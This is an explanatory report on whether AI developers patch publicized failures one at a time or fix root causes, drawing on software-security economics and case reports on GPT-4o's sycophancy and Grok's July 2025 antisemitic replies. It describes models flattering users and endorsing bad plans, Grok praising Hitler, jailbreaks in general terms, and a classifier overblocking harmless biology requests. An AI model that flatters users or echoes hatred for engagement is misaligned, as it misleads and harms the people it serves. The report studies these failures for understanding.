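# Whether AI developers face incentives to patch publicized failures one at a time

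## Patching one failure, removing its cause and covering its whole class

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep changing them after release. Some changes respond to a publicized failure, a fault in a deployed system that draws attention through social media, the press, a researcher's report or a government. The fault may be an embarrassing answer or a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The developer can make a single-failure patch, which stops the reported fault and little else, or a root-cause fix, which changes whatever produced the fault. It can also attempt a class-level fix, which stops a whole kind of failure, including cases that nobody has reported. The question is which of these responses developers have the most incentive to choose, given what customers,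 competitors, journalists and regulators reward.

### Where a developer can make the change

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. At OpenAI this means training on examples of ideal answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in use, the developer places a system prompt (standing instructions) before every conversation and may add safety classifiers, smaller models that inspect requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A developer can repair a failure in any of these layers, and the repair can take from hours to months.

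Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to patch a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff concluded on a Sunday that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt that night. Such a change needs no training and costs almost nothing. But system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

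A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI began its rollback on the Monday and took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. A rollback removes every fault the update introduced, known or unknown, along with whatever the update improved. It does not fix faults that the earlier version also has.

Classifiers take longer, and their users bear much of the burden. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that narrowing the classifier took several weeks of rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining. The new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, which suggests that the first version had produced many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

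New post-training takes weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Some repairs also need outside expertise. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, which it deployed eight weeks after launching GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. Retraining can also introduce new faults. Each change in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

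Finally, a developer can change its release process, meaning the tests and decisions that come before a launch. This doesn't fix the fault already in the product, and it can delay every later launch. Before the April 2025 episode, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Afterwards it committed to holding back models over such behaviour even when user trials looked good.

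### Two separate distinctions

People often call a repair "deep" or "superficial", which conflates whether it removes the cause with whether it covers the whole class. Software security has clearer terms. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone (2021), who worked at Project Zero, a Google team that studies previously unknown software flaws, called a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and comprehensive if it also covers every variant. She observed that vendors often blocked only the route used in the sample attack. Stone (2022) described a Windows patch that did this and left the underlying flaw in place, so attackers reached it another way.

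In software, removing a failure's cause and covering its whole class usually go together, because engineers generally need to understand the root cause before they can look for variants. AI developers can easily do one without the other. They can put a filter in front of a model without knowing why the model misbehaves, and they can remove the cause of one oddity while leaving the conditions that will produce the next.

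OpenAI's models had acquired a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The company removed the signal, but one newer model had already begun training, so it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

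| | Covers little beyond the reported failure | Covers the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the cause in place** | A line in the Codex system prompt against mentioning goblins | A classifier that blocks nearly all biology requests, while the model keeps its knowledge of biology |
| **Removes the cause** | Removing the reward signal that favoured goblin metaphors | Changing the reward signals and the release process so that sycophancy neither arises nor ships (in aim) |

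Whether a repair covers a whole class of failures depends on how one defines the class. OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data, so its repair covered a good deal of the class "irrelevant creatures", but only one case of the class "verbal habits that a badly chosen reward spreads through a model", since a different reward could start another habit. Anyone who claims to have fixed a whole class should therefore say which class they mean.

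The rows are no easier, because a failure can have several causes, which is why the words "in aim" in the table matter. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains formally how this can happen. It proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, increases sycophancy when agreeable answers make up a disproportionate share of the high-scoring answers the model could already produce. On that account, the reward is the right place to intervene.

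But rewards may be only one cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured open models at successive stages of training and found that base models already showed high rates of "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model swaps a right answer for a wrong one after the user objects. Agreement with users' opinions, however, was lowest in the base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this discrepancy to measurement. The number of changed answers depends on both how much the user's claim sways the model and how confident the model was in its first answer, and post-training changes the confidence far more. A company that corrects its reward signal may therefore remove one cause and leave another.

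### Two views of what developers have reason to do

One view is that public attention rewards fast, visible and narrow repairs. Scott Alexander expressed it early, in a December 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten about how the leading AI companies could not control their own systems. OpenAI had recently released ChatGPT. He described a cat-and-mouse game in which a company trains its chatbot never to produce offensive sentences, journalists trick it into producing one, and the company withdraws the product or promises to do better. Alexander guessed that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the public would find bad prompts for free, and that it was now training against the thousands people had found. He thought this would probably solve the company's "immediate PR problem", but he worried that OpenAI had "no incentive to pivot until it starts failing".

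Alexander granted that such training generalizes, so that a model trained out of a racist sentence also becomes less likely to produce a sexist one. But he argued that the gains diminish. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had needed six thousand examples of bad output to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model, and he supposed that another six thousand might halve it again without the rate ever reaching zero. He also expected fixes for some failures to bring back others, since punishing unhelpful answers can encourage false ones. Even so, he allowed that the method might make chatbots as secure as ordinary computer systems, which only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break into. A company can therefore stop being embarrassed long before its model stops failing. It then has little incentive to fix the remaining failures, which do it little harm until one of them is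 disastrous.

Alexander inferred OpenAI's incentives from the method it used, but his essay also reports that people at the leading companies told him they had no better technique. Engineers who do not know how to remove the cause of a failure will patch its symptoms whatever the market rewards, so the method alone does not show what OpenAI's incentives were.

The opposing view is that large developers now have good reasons to remove the cause of a fault. They are few, and the public watches them closely; 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by the time of OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the rollback. If the cause stays in the training data or the rewards, the fault can return in the next model and embarrass the company again. These firms also retrain often, so they can fix the cause in a training run they would have done anyway. And they have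 better tools for finding causes than they had in 2022. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models search real conversations for unanticipated faults, using users' reactions as a clue, and then diagnose what went wrong.

This view also has support from outside the companies. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, published by the American think tank AEI, points out that scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply in 2025 while models grew more capable. It credits automated auditing with making alignment more like an engineering target, but adds that the trend may not last. The falling scores don't show developers' motives, because a developer could lower them by removing causes or by training against whatever the audits measure. Much of the remaining testimony comes from the companies themselves,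 which have an interest in describing their repairs as thorough.

### Telling the two apart

The simplest test is whether similar failures keep appearing, as they should if developers repair only what people report. In software, they do. Stone found that six of the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor had a fix) detected in 2020 closely resembled flaws already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 zero-days were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. But recurrence does not always mean that the first repair was narrow. One of the 2022 flaws, in the WebKit browser engine, had been fixed in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix.

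A sharper test uses held-out variants, which are cases of the same kind as a known failure that the developer did not use in making the fix. A fix that works on the published prompt but fails on a paraphrase is a single-failure patch, whatever the developer claims. Developers' own figures on this need some care. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The average score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Training against such a score should lower it, so the preliminary figures from live traffic are more persuasive. They show that sycophantic answers were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying ones.

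A developer's spending is evidence of its priorities because thorough repairs are expensive. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) attributes poor patches largely to engineers lacking the time and money to find root causes and look for variants. A developer that pays for this work, or knowingly annoys customers with false positives, has shown that it cares about more than avoiding bad press. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against cyber misuse in the month before Fable 5's launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company spent that money on covering a class of failure before anyone had publicized a failure of that model. This supports the second view, although it reveals little about the incentives that publicity creates.

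A company can easily announce a change to its release rules and never hold back a model because of it. OpenAI launched the sycophantic update because the users who tried it liked it, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its new rule will make a difference only if the company later holds back a model that users like.

Both views predict a fast patch, so seeing one doesn't help decide between them. Stone noted that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively, and a sensible company will often do the quick thing first. OpenAI's prompt change of April 2025 would have looked the same to an outsider whether or not the company meant to retrain against sycophancy. The retrained model, GPT-5, arrived more than three months later. In the goblin case, OpenAI had found and removed the cause but still needed a line in the prompt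 for a model whose training had started too early to benefit. Evidence that distinguishes the two views therefore tends to arrive with the next model. The strongest argument for the first view is that public attention may have moved on by then, leaving the developer with less to lose by skipping the comprehensive fix.

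## Economic models and market studies: why firms ship first and patch later

Economists were studying how software firms handle faults about twenty years before ChatGPT. Most of their models concern when a firm releases a product and how much it spends on repairs afterwards. These decisions come just before the choice between patching a single failure and fixing the whole class of failures it belongs to. A firm that plans to repair its product after release has decided to let users find some of the faults, and publicity then influences which ones it repairs.

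### How cheap patches bring the release forward

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a firm that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it later. If the firm releases early instead of testing longer, customers get the program sooner and the firm starts earning sooner, but customers put up with more bugs until the patches arrive.

The trade-off depends on market size because a patch has a fixed cost and almost no cost per copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a patch costs $1 million to write and saves each customer $2 of trouble. With 100,000 customers it is worth $200,000, and the vendor has no reason to write it. With ten million customers it is worth $20 million. The larger vendor can therefore count on fixing its program later and has less reason to worry about bugs at release. A carmaker, by contrast, pays for every repair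 separately. A recall that costs $300 a car and saves each owner $200 costs more than it saves, however many cars are sold. *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that software vendors in larger markets release earlier and with more bugs, while market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist ships more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods but invests more in support afterwards.

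In a working version of the model, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) described patching and early release as strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more profitable. By the same logic, an AI developer that gets better at finding and repairing faults in live use may launch sooner, and users may encounter as many faults as before.

The model is more favorable to vendors than its title suggests. A monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it can't charge customers for the full value of having the program sooner and so gives too little weight to their waiting. When two firms compete in the 2003 version, the one that offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it makes up for them with the earlier release and better patching.

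So an early, buggy release is not in itself evidence that a firm is neglecting its customers. But this defence is strongest when the people who suffer from the bugs also gain from the early release. If the bugs harm anyone else, the socially best release date is later. The predictions also don't cover how broad the repairs will be. A firm with a large patching budget would release early whether it spent the money on patching single failures or on fixing root causes.

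### The race for market share

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gave a different reason for shipping early. Anderson argued that information technology markets tend to produce one dominant firm because a product is often worth more to each user when others use it too, the first copy costs a great deal and later copies very little, and customers who have invested in a product find it expensive to switch. Getting in early therefore matters enormously, and Anderson thought it "perfectly rational" under such conditions for a vendor to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Vendors also need other companies to write programs for their platform, and strict security makes those companies' work harder.

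Chatbots fit this description only in part. Training a large model is expensive, but serving each additional user also costs money because every answer uses computing power. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when other people use it too. Many business customers can also switch to another company's model with modest changes to their own software. Being first is therefore probably worth less than it was for Windows. But easy switching also means that a developer can lose customers over a bad failure as well as a late launch.

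Anderson's argument about who pays for failures applies to AI more directly. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals using that computer to attack someone else's.

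An AI developer bears more of the harm from some faults than from others. An offensive answer embarrasses the developer, which gives it a reason to fix the fault. A jailbreak that helps a fraudster write convincing letters mainly hurts the people who receive them, and they may never learn which model wrote them. The market therefore gives developers more reason to fix the first kind of fault, even when the second does more damage.

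Customers also have trouble seeing how thorough a repair is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which sellers offer 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $2,000 at most, so the owners of good cars withdraw and the price falls to $1,000. Repairs can present a similar problem, because anyone can check that last week's jailbreak no longer works, but very few customers can test a hundred unpublished variants. A developer that blocks them all may get no more credit than one that blocks only the published prompt.

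Outside evaluation would help, but Anderson warned that it creates its own incentives. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, vendors chose and paid their evaluators, so they had a reason to look for lenient ones.

Anderson's paper contains an early argument for fixing whole classes of bugs at once. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times the testing he assumes. The corrected figures strengthen his argument.) Patching all 10,000 would slow the attacker by only 1%. He then supposed that half the dangerous bugs were stack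 overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might remove them all at once and halve the attacker's rate of success.

Patching published failures one at a time works better for embarrassing answers than for jailbreaks. Ordinary users keep running into the same common faults, so fixing those faults helps them. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so patching the published ones barely reduces the danger.

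### What publicity costs a software vendor

Vendors would have little reason to repair flaws quickly if publicity cost them nothing. In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal measured that cost with an event study, which compares a share price's movement around an announcement with the movement expected given the wider market. They collected vulnerability reports from national newspapers and industry sources, and found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when a flaw was reported. In the 2007 journal version, which covered roughly 150 announcements, vendors lost more when the flaw was severe, when they were small or faced strong competition, and when they had no patch ready on the day of the announcement.

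For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million, which would pay for a lot of comprehensive repair. But the average is probably too high for ordinary flaws, because newspapers report the more serious ones. The study also understates what a vendor's reputation for poor quality costs it, because investors who already expect flaws in its products will have marked the shares down beforehand. The announcement then moves the price only if the flaw is worse than they expected.

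The result most relevant to the choice of repair is that vendors without a patch lose more. This gives vendors a reason to have a patch ready on the day a flaw is announced, but not to make it cover the flaw's variants, since investors can't see whether it does. A vendor that covers the variants benefits later, if at all, by avoiding further announcements.

Studies of patching speed are also limited because disclosure is not random, and some flaws become public because they are serious. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made an unpatched vendor about two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. An effect this large is hard to attribute to the seriousness of the disclosed flaws alone.

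Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected how long each vendor took to patch. Part of this effect came from companies in other markets that had the same flaw. AI companies may face a similar effect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and the first company to respond draws attention to the others.

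This is good evidence that publicity speeds up patches. It doesn't show whether publicity makes them better, because measuring speed doesn't distinguish a patch that blocks only the published attack from one that removes the underlying flaw. The recurring zero-days that Stone found in 2020 and 2022 suggest that many patches left the underlying flaw in place.

### Microsoft's change of course in 2002

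Sometimes publicity does lead a company to work on whole classes of failure. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. In a note titled *Nimda Worm Shows You Can't Always Patch Fast Enough*, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look at competing products. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo, titled *Trustworthy Computing*, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

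Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws. It also made a change of the kind Anderson had suggested, adding a compiler option that inserted a check into programs. The check detected many stack overflows as they happened and shut the program down before an attacker could take control. This was a class-level fix, but it left the bugs in the code.

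In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited an overflow in a part of Windows that the review had missed. One of the incomplete patches that Stone described twenty years later was Microsoft's.

Microsoft's circumstances in 2002 were unusual. Two attacks had exploited the same product within months of each other, so nobody could dismiss either as a freak event. A trusted adviser was telling large customers to consider leaving. Microsoft was also rich enough to stop work on its main product, and it expected to be selling Windows for many years. A company faces much less pressure from a series of unrelated public embarrassments that are each forgotten within a week.

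### What carries over to AI

Large AI developers have the most reputation to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which an incumbent company damages its reputation unless its AI system meets a demanding safety standard, while a new company can get by with a lower one. Data that makes a system safer does not always make it perform better, so the incumbent gives up some performance to meet the stricter standard. In this model, the amount of data a new company needs to compete can be far less than the incumbent has.

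The model assumes that well-known firms lose more from failures, so its conclusions can't serve as evidence that they do. The assumption is plausible but in some tension with Telang and Wattal's finding that small vendors lost a larger share of their value, although a large firm can lose a smaller percentage and still lose more money. The model also assumes that the public can tell how safe a system is. If people can see only whether published failures still occur, an incumbent can protect its reputation by patching those failures.

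Share prices are some evidence that AI failures are expensive. In February 2023, Google advertised its Bard chatbot with an answer that contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares of its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7% in a day, erasing about $100 billion in market value. They fell by about 4% in a day in February 2024, after Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people. Both falls were much larger than the 0.6% average for software flaws.

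But the two days were picked because the share-price falls were large. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before the first fall, and investors may have worried more about Google's search business than about an error in astronomy. Researchers also can't run such a test on a company without traded shares, such as OpenAI when it rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025.

**Central hosting.** Most chatbots run on computers the developer owns or rents, while older software ran on the customer's. The developer can therefore change the product for everyone at once, but it also bears more of the cost when something goes wrong. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) models this difference for ordinary software. It finds that a vendor that hosts its own software nevertheless does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them than a vendor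 whose customers run the software themselves. The hosting vendor makes more profit despite its higher costs, and may still leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient.

Hosting therefore gives no reason to expect AI developers to ship later or repair more. It may encourage them to do the opposite, particularly because a hosted model is easy to roll back, which limits the damage from a bad launch and so makes a risky one more attractive. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version but can't replace the copies already in use, so it has more reason to find faults before release.

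A software patch usually costs the developer nothing more once customers have installed it, and the same is true of retraining once the new model is in use. A safety classifier, however, has to run on every request, so its cost grows with the number of users, just as a carmaker's repair bill grows with the number of cars sold. The model of Arora, Caulkins and Telang therefore fits changes to training better than it fits classifiers. A large customer base also doesn't necessarily make a broad filter worthwhile, because more customers means more false positives.

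Microsoft could expect to recover the cost of its 2002 security work over many years of Windows sales. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a fix that works only on that model has little time to recover its cost. But training data, tests and corrected reward signals can be reused for the next model, and a developer that can carry its fixes forward has a much stronger reason to make them thorough.

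An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code usually knows which error is gone, but retraining a model on a reported failure may stop many similar failures or hardly any. This uncertainty makes an expensive fix for a whole class of failures riskier, since it may stop only half of them. It also means that a cheap patch for one failure may stop more failures than the developer intended.

### A worked example

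An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a class of failures has 20 variants, and each unpatched variant has a 0.1 probability of becoming public in any quarter. Each variant that becomes public costs the developer 6 units, 5 in lost reputation and 1 for the patch. The developer could instead make a class-level fix at launch, which costs 30 units and stops all 20 variants.

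In the first quarter, the developer can expect two variants to become public, at a cost of 12. It patches them, which leaves 18. In the second quarter, it can expect 1.8 of those to become public, at a cost of 10.8. After *T* quarters, the expected total cost is 6 × 20 × (1 − 0.9^*T*).

| Quarters in service | Expected public failures | Cost to the firm of patching one at a time | Cost including harm to others |
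|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 22.8 | 79.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 32.5 | 113.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 41.3 | 144.4 |

Patching one failure at a time is cheaper than the class-level fix if the model stays in service for less than about 2.7 quarters, or eight months, and more expensive after that. It costs 22.8 over two quarters and 41.3 over four. A developer that replaces its models twice a year will therefore choose single-failure patches, while one that replaces them once a year will choose the class-level fix, even if both care equally about their users.

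The last column adds the harm to other people, 15 per failure. Over two quarters, patching one failure at a time costs society 79.8, against 30 for the class-level fix. The class-level fix is better for society even if the model is in service for only one quarter. The firm still prefers patches for a two-quarter model because it pays only 6 of the 21 that each failure costs. It wouldn't have to bear the full harm to change its choice. If it bore 2 of the 15, patching would cost it 30.4 over two quarters, slightly more than the class-level fix.

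The answer depends on how much reputation a firm loses per failure. For a famous firm that loses 10 each time, two quarters of patching would cost 41.8, so it would make the class-level fix even for a short-lived model. But if journalists lose interest in repeated failures and the loss drops to 2, a full year of patching would cost only 20.6.

The choice also depends on how many variants each fix stops, which is uncertain. If the class-level fix covers 14 of the 20 variants, it saves 28.9 over four quarters, slightly less than it cost. If each cheap patch also stops one unreported variant, a year of patching costs about 35.4, and patching remains cheaper until partway through the fourth quarter.

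Now suppose that a government suspends the product after each public failure until the developer has blocked that failure. (Fable 5 was suspended in 2026.) Each week of suspension costs the firm 4, a quick patch takes one week, and a class-level fix takes eight. Before launch, the firm must then count each public failure as a cost of 10 instead of 6. These costs total 38 over two quarters, so the threat of suspension makes the class-level fix worth its cost of 30.

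Once a suspension has begun, any firm would release a quick patch, which costs 1 plus 4 for the week the product is offline. Staying offline for the class-level fix would cost 30 for the work and 32 in lost weeks. The firm could still build that fix after the product returns, but if 18 variants remain and the model has one quarter left in service, the expected failures would cost it only 18, less than the 30 for the fix. To preserve the incentive to build the class-level fix, the government would have to make the product's return depend on held-out variants as well as the reported failure, and accept that users will be without it for longer.

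## Case reports: embarrassing chatbot outputs and what developers changed

The costs in that example were invented. Outsiders rarely learn what a real failure cost the developer, but they can often find out what the developer changed and in what order. Six episodes between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

These cases are a biased sample. Each became famous, which most faults never do, and much of the public information about them comes from the companies. A company has more reason to publish a detailed account when the repair was thorough, so these accounts probably make repairs look more thorough than they usually are. But journalists return to famous failures to see whether they still happen, and find relapses that nobody would look for in obscure ones.

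### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI started releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users shared conversations in which ChatGPT effusively praised their plans, including bad ones. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model had become too sycophantic. The company changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April.

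On the Tuesday, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticized this first explanation as thin. He was delighted with the second, which OpenAI published on 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

According to the fuller account, two changes to the rewards may have caused the sycophancy: users' ratings had started to count, and the primary signal, which had restrained it, had lost influence. Invented numbers show how changes that look harmless alone can together produce flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

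| | Score of the honest answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings added with a weight of 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Primary signal reduced to a weight of 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both changes the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training then repeatedly pushes the model toward it.

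OpenAI tested the combined update as well as its parts. Its trial with a small group of users measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating that had favoured flattery in training, so a flattering model was likely to pass.

People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly raised it during the hands-on testing of this update, though some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust favourable numbers over the testers' unease. A company that competes for users can easily make this mistake, because a delay will certainly hurt it, while a tester's unease may prove unfounded.

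OpenAI's later fix combined new release rules with retraining. The rules cover far more than flattery, since OpenAI also committed to hold back models for problems with reliability, deception or hallucination. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testers more say, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The retraining reached users with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in October OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

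### Flattery in later models

OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers fell by more than two thirds with GPT-5, and several outside tests also showed improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in the interfaces ordinary people use, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still a substantial amount of both. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, researchers in New York and London found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did less to encourage delusional thinking and dependence.

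*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model through the same API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Developers can change a model without telling anyone, so an outside audit may be out of date before it is published.

The improvement also has limits. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps pressing for a preferred answer over five messages. A typical user might be a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants the chatbot to agree. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave way in some respect in 27.4% of 390 such conversations. Rates among the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the study favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. But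 94% of the failures cited came after the first reply, so a test that stops there will miss most of them.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against whatever the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour, and there had been no significant trend since 2024. They may have seen no progress because they compared the models only on their first replies. A company could remove the gushing compliments of April 2025 without affecting this measure.

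*Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests why milder sycophancy is hard to remove. In every family of open models it tested, emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply when the models were trained on examples of good answers, before reinforcement learning began. If OpenAI's models develop the same way, correcting a reward signal would leave much of this behaviour in place.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer, saying its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026. OpenAI had just spent months training flattery out of its models, and some of its most loyal customers missed the more flattering one, though they may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery.

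Experiments on whether people want sycophantic chatbots seem to conflict. A study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes where people on Reddit had judged that user to be in the wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Participants preferred the flattering models, even though one conversation with such a model made them less willing to apologize. The researchers concluded that this creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", as quoted in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary version, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points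 less likely to want it again.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared flattering answers with unflattering ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery. If so, demand would push a company to undo an excess like that of April 2025 but leave the ordinary level alone, which is roughly what the measurements show.

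A developer that wanted to go further could do so with little effort, at least in tests. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a system prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. The same prompt also made the model colder. In a separate set of conversations, its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules. These effects are much larger than one would expect from OpenAI's 2025 remark that prompts have a limited influence compared with post-training.

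OpenAI can't attribute all of its progress to what it learned from the April 2025 scandal. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical tests on four years of models from many companies and found that a model's tendency to hold its position under pressure correlates with its generation. That looks more like an industry-wide change than one company's response. Google's models also changed without a comparable outcry over flattery. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0.

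### Grok, July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the code behind Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed that morning and disabled the replies after the update had been live for 16 hours. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI gave its full explanation late on Friday 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it.

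According to xAI, the update had accidentally restored old instructions. Engineers ran experiments to find the ones responsible and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led the model to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo any hatred already in a thread.

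xAI removed the old code, said it had restructured the entire system to prevent further abuse, and published the new system prompt. Outsiders could read the prompt, and such prompts also provide a dated record of quick fixes, but they had no way to check the restructuring.

Removing the instructions removed one cause of the failure. But the instructions were three vague sentences about tone. They did not tell the model to praise Hitler, and a model with sounder training would probably not have done so. The explanation quoted by Engadget covers code and instructions but does not mention retraining the model.

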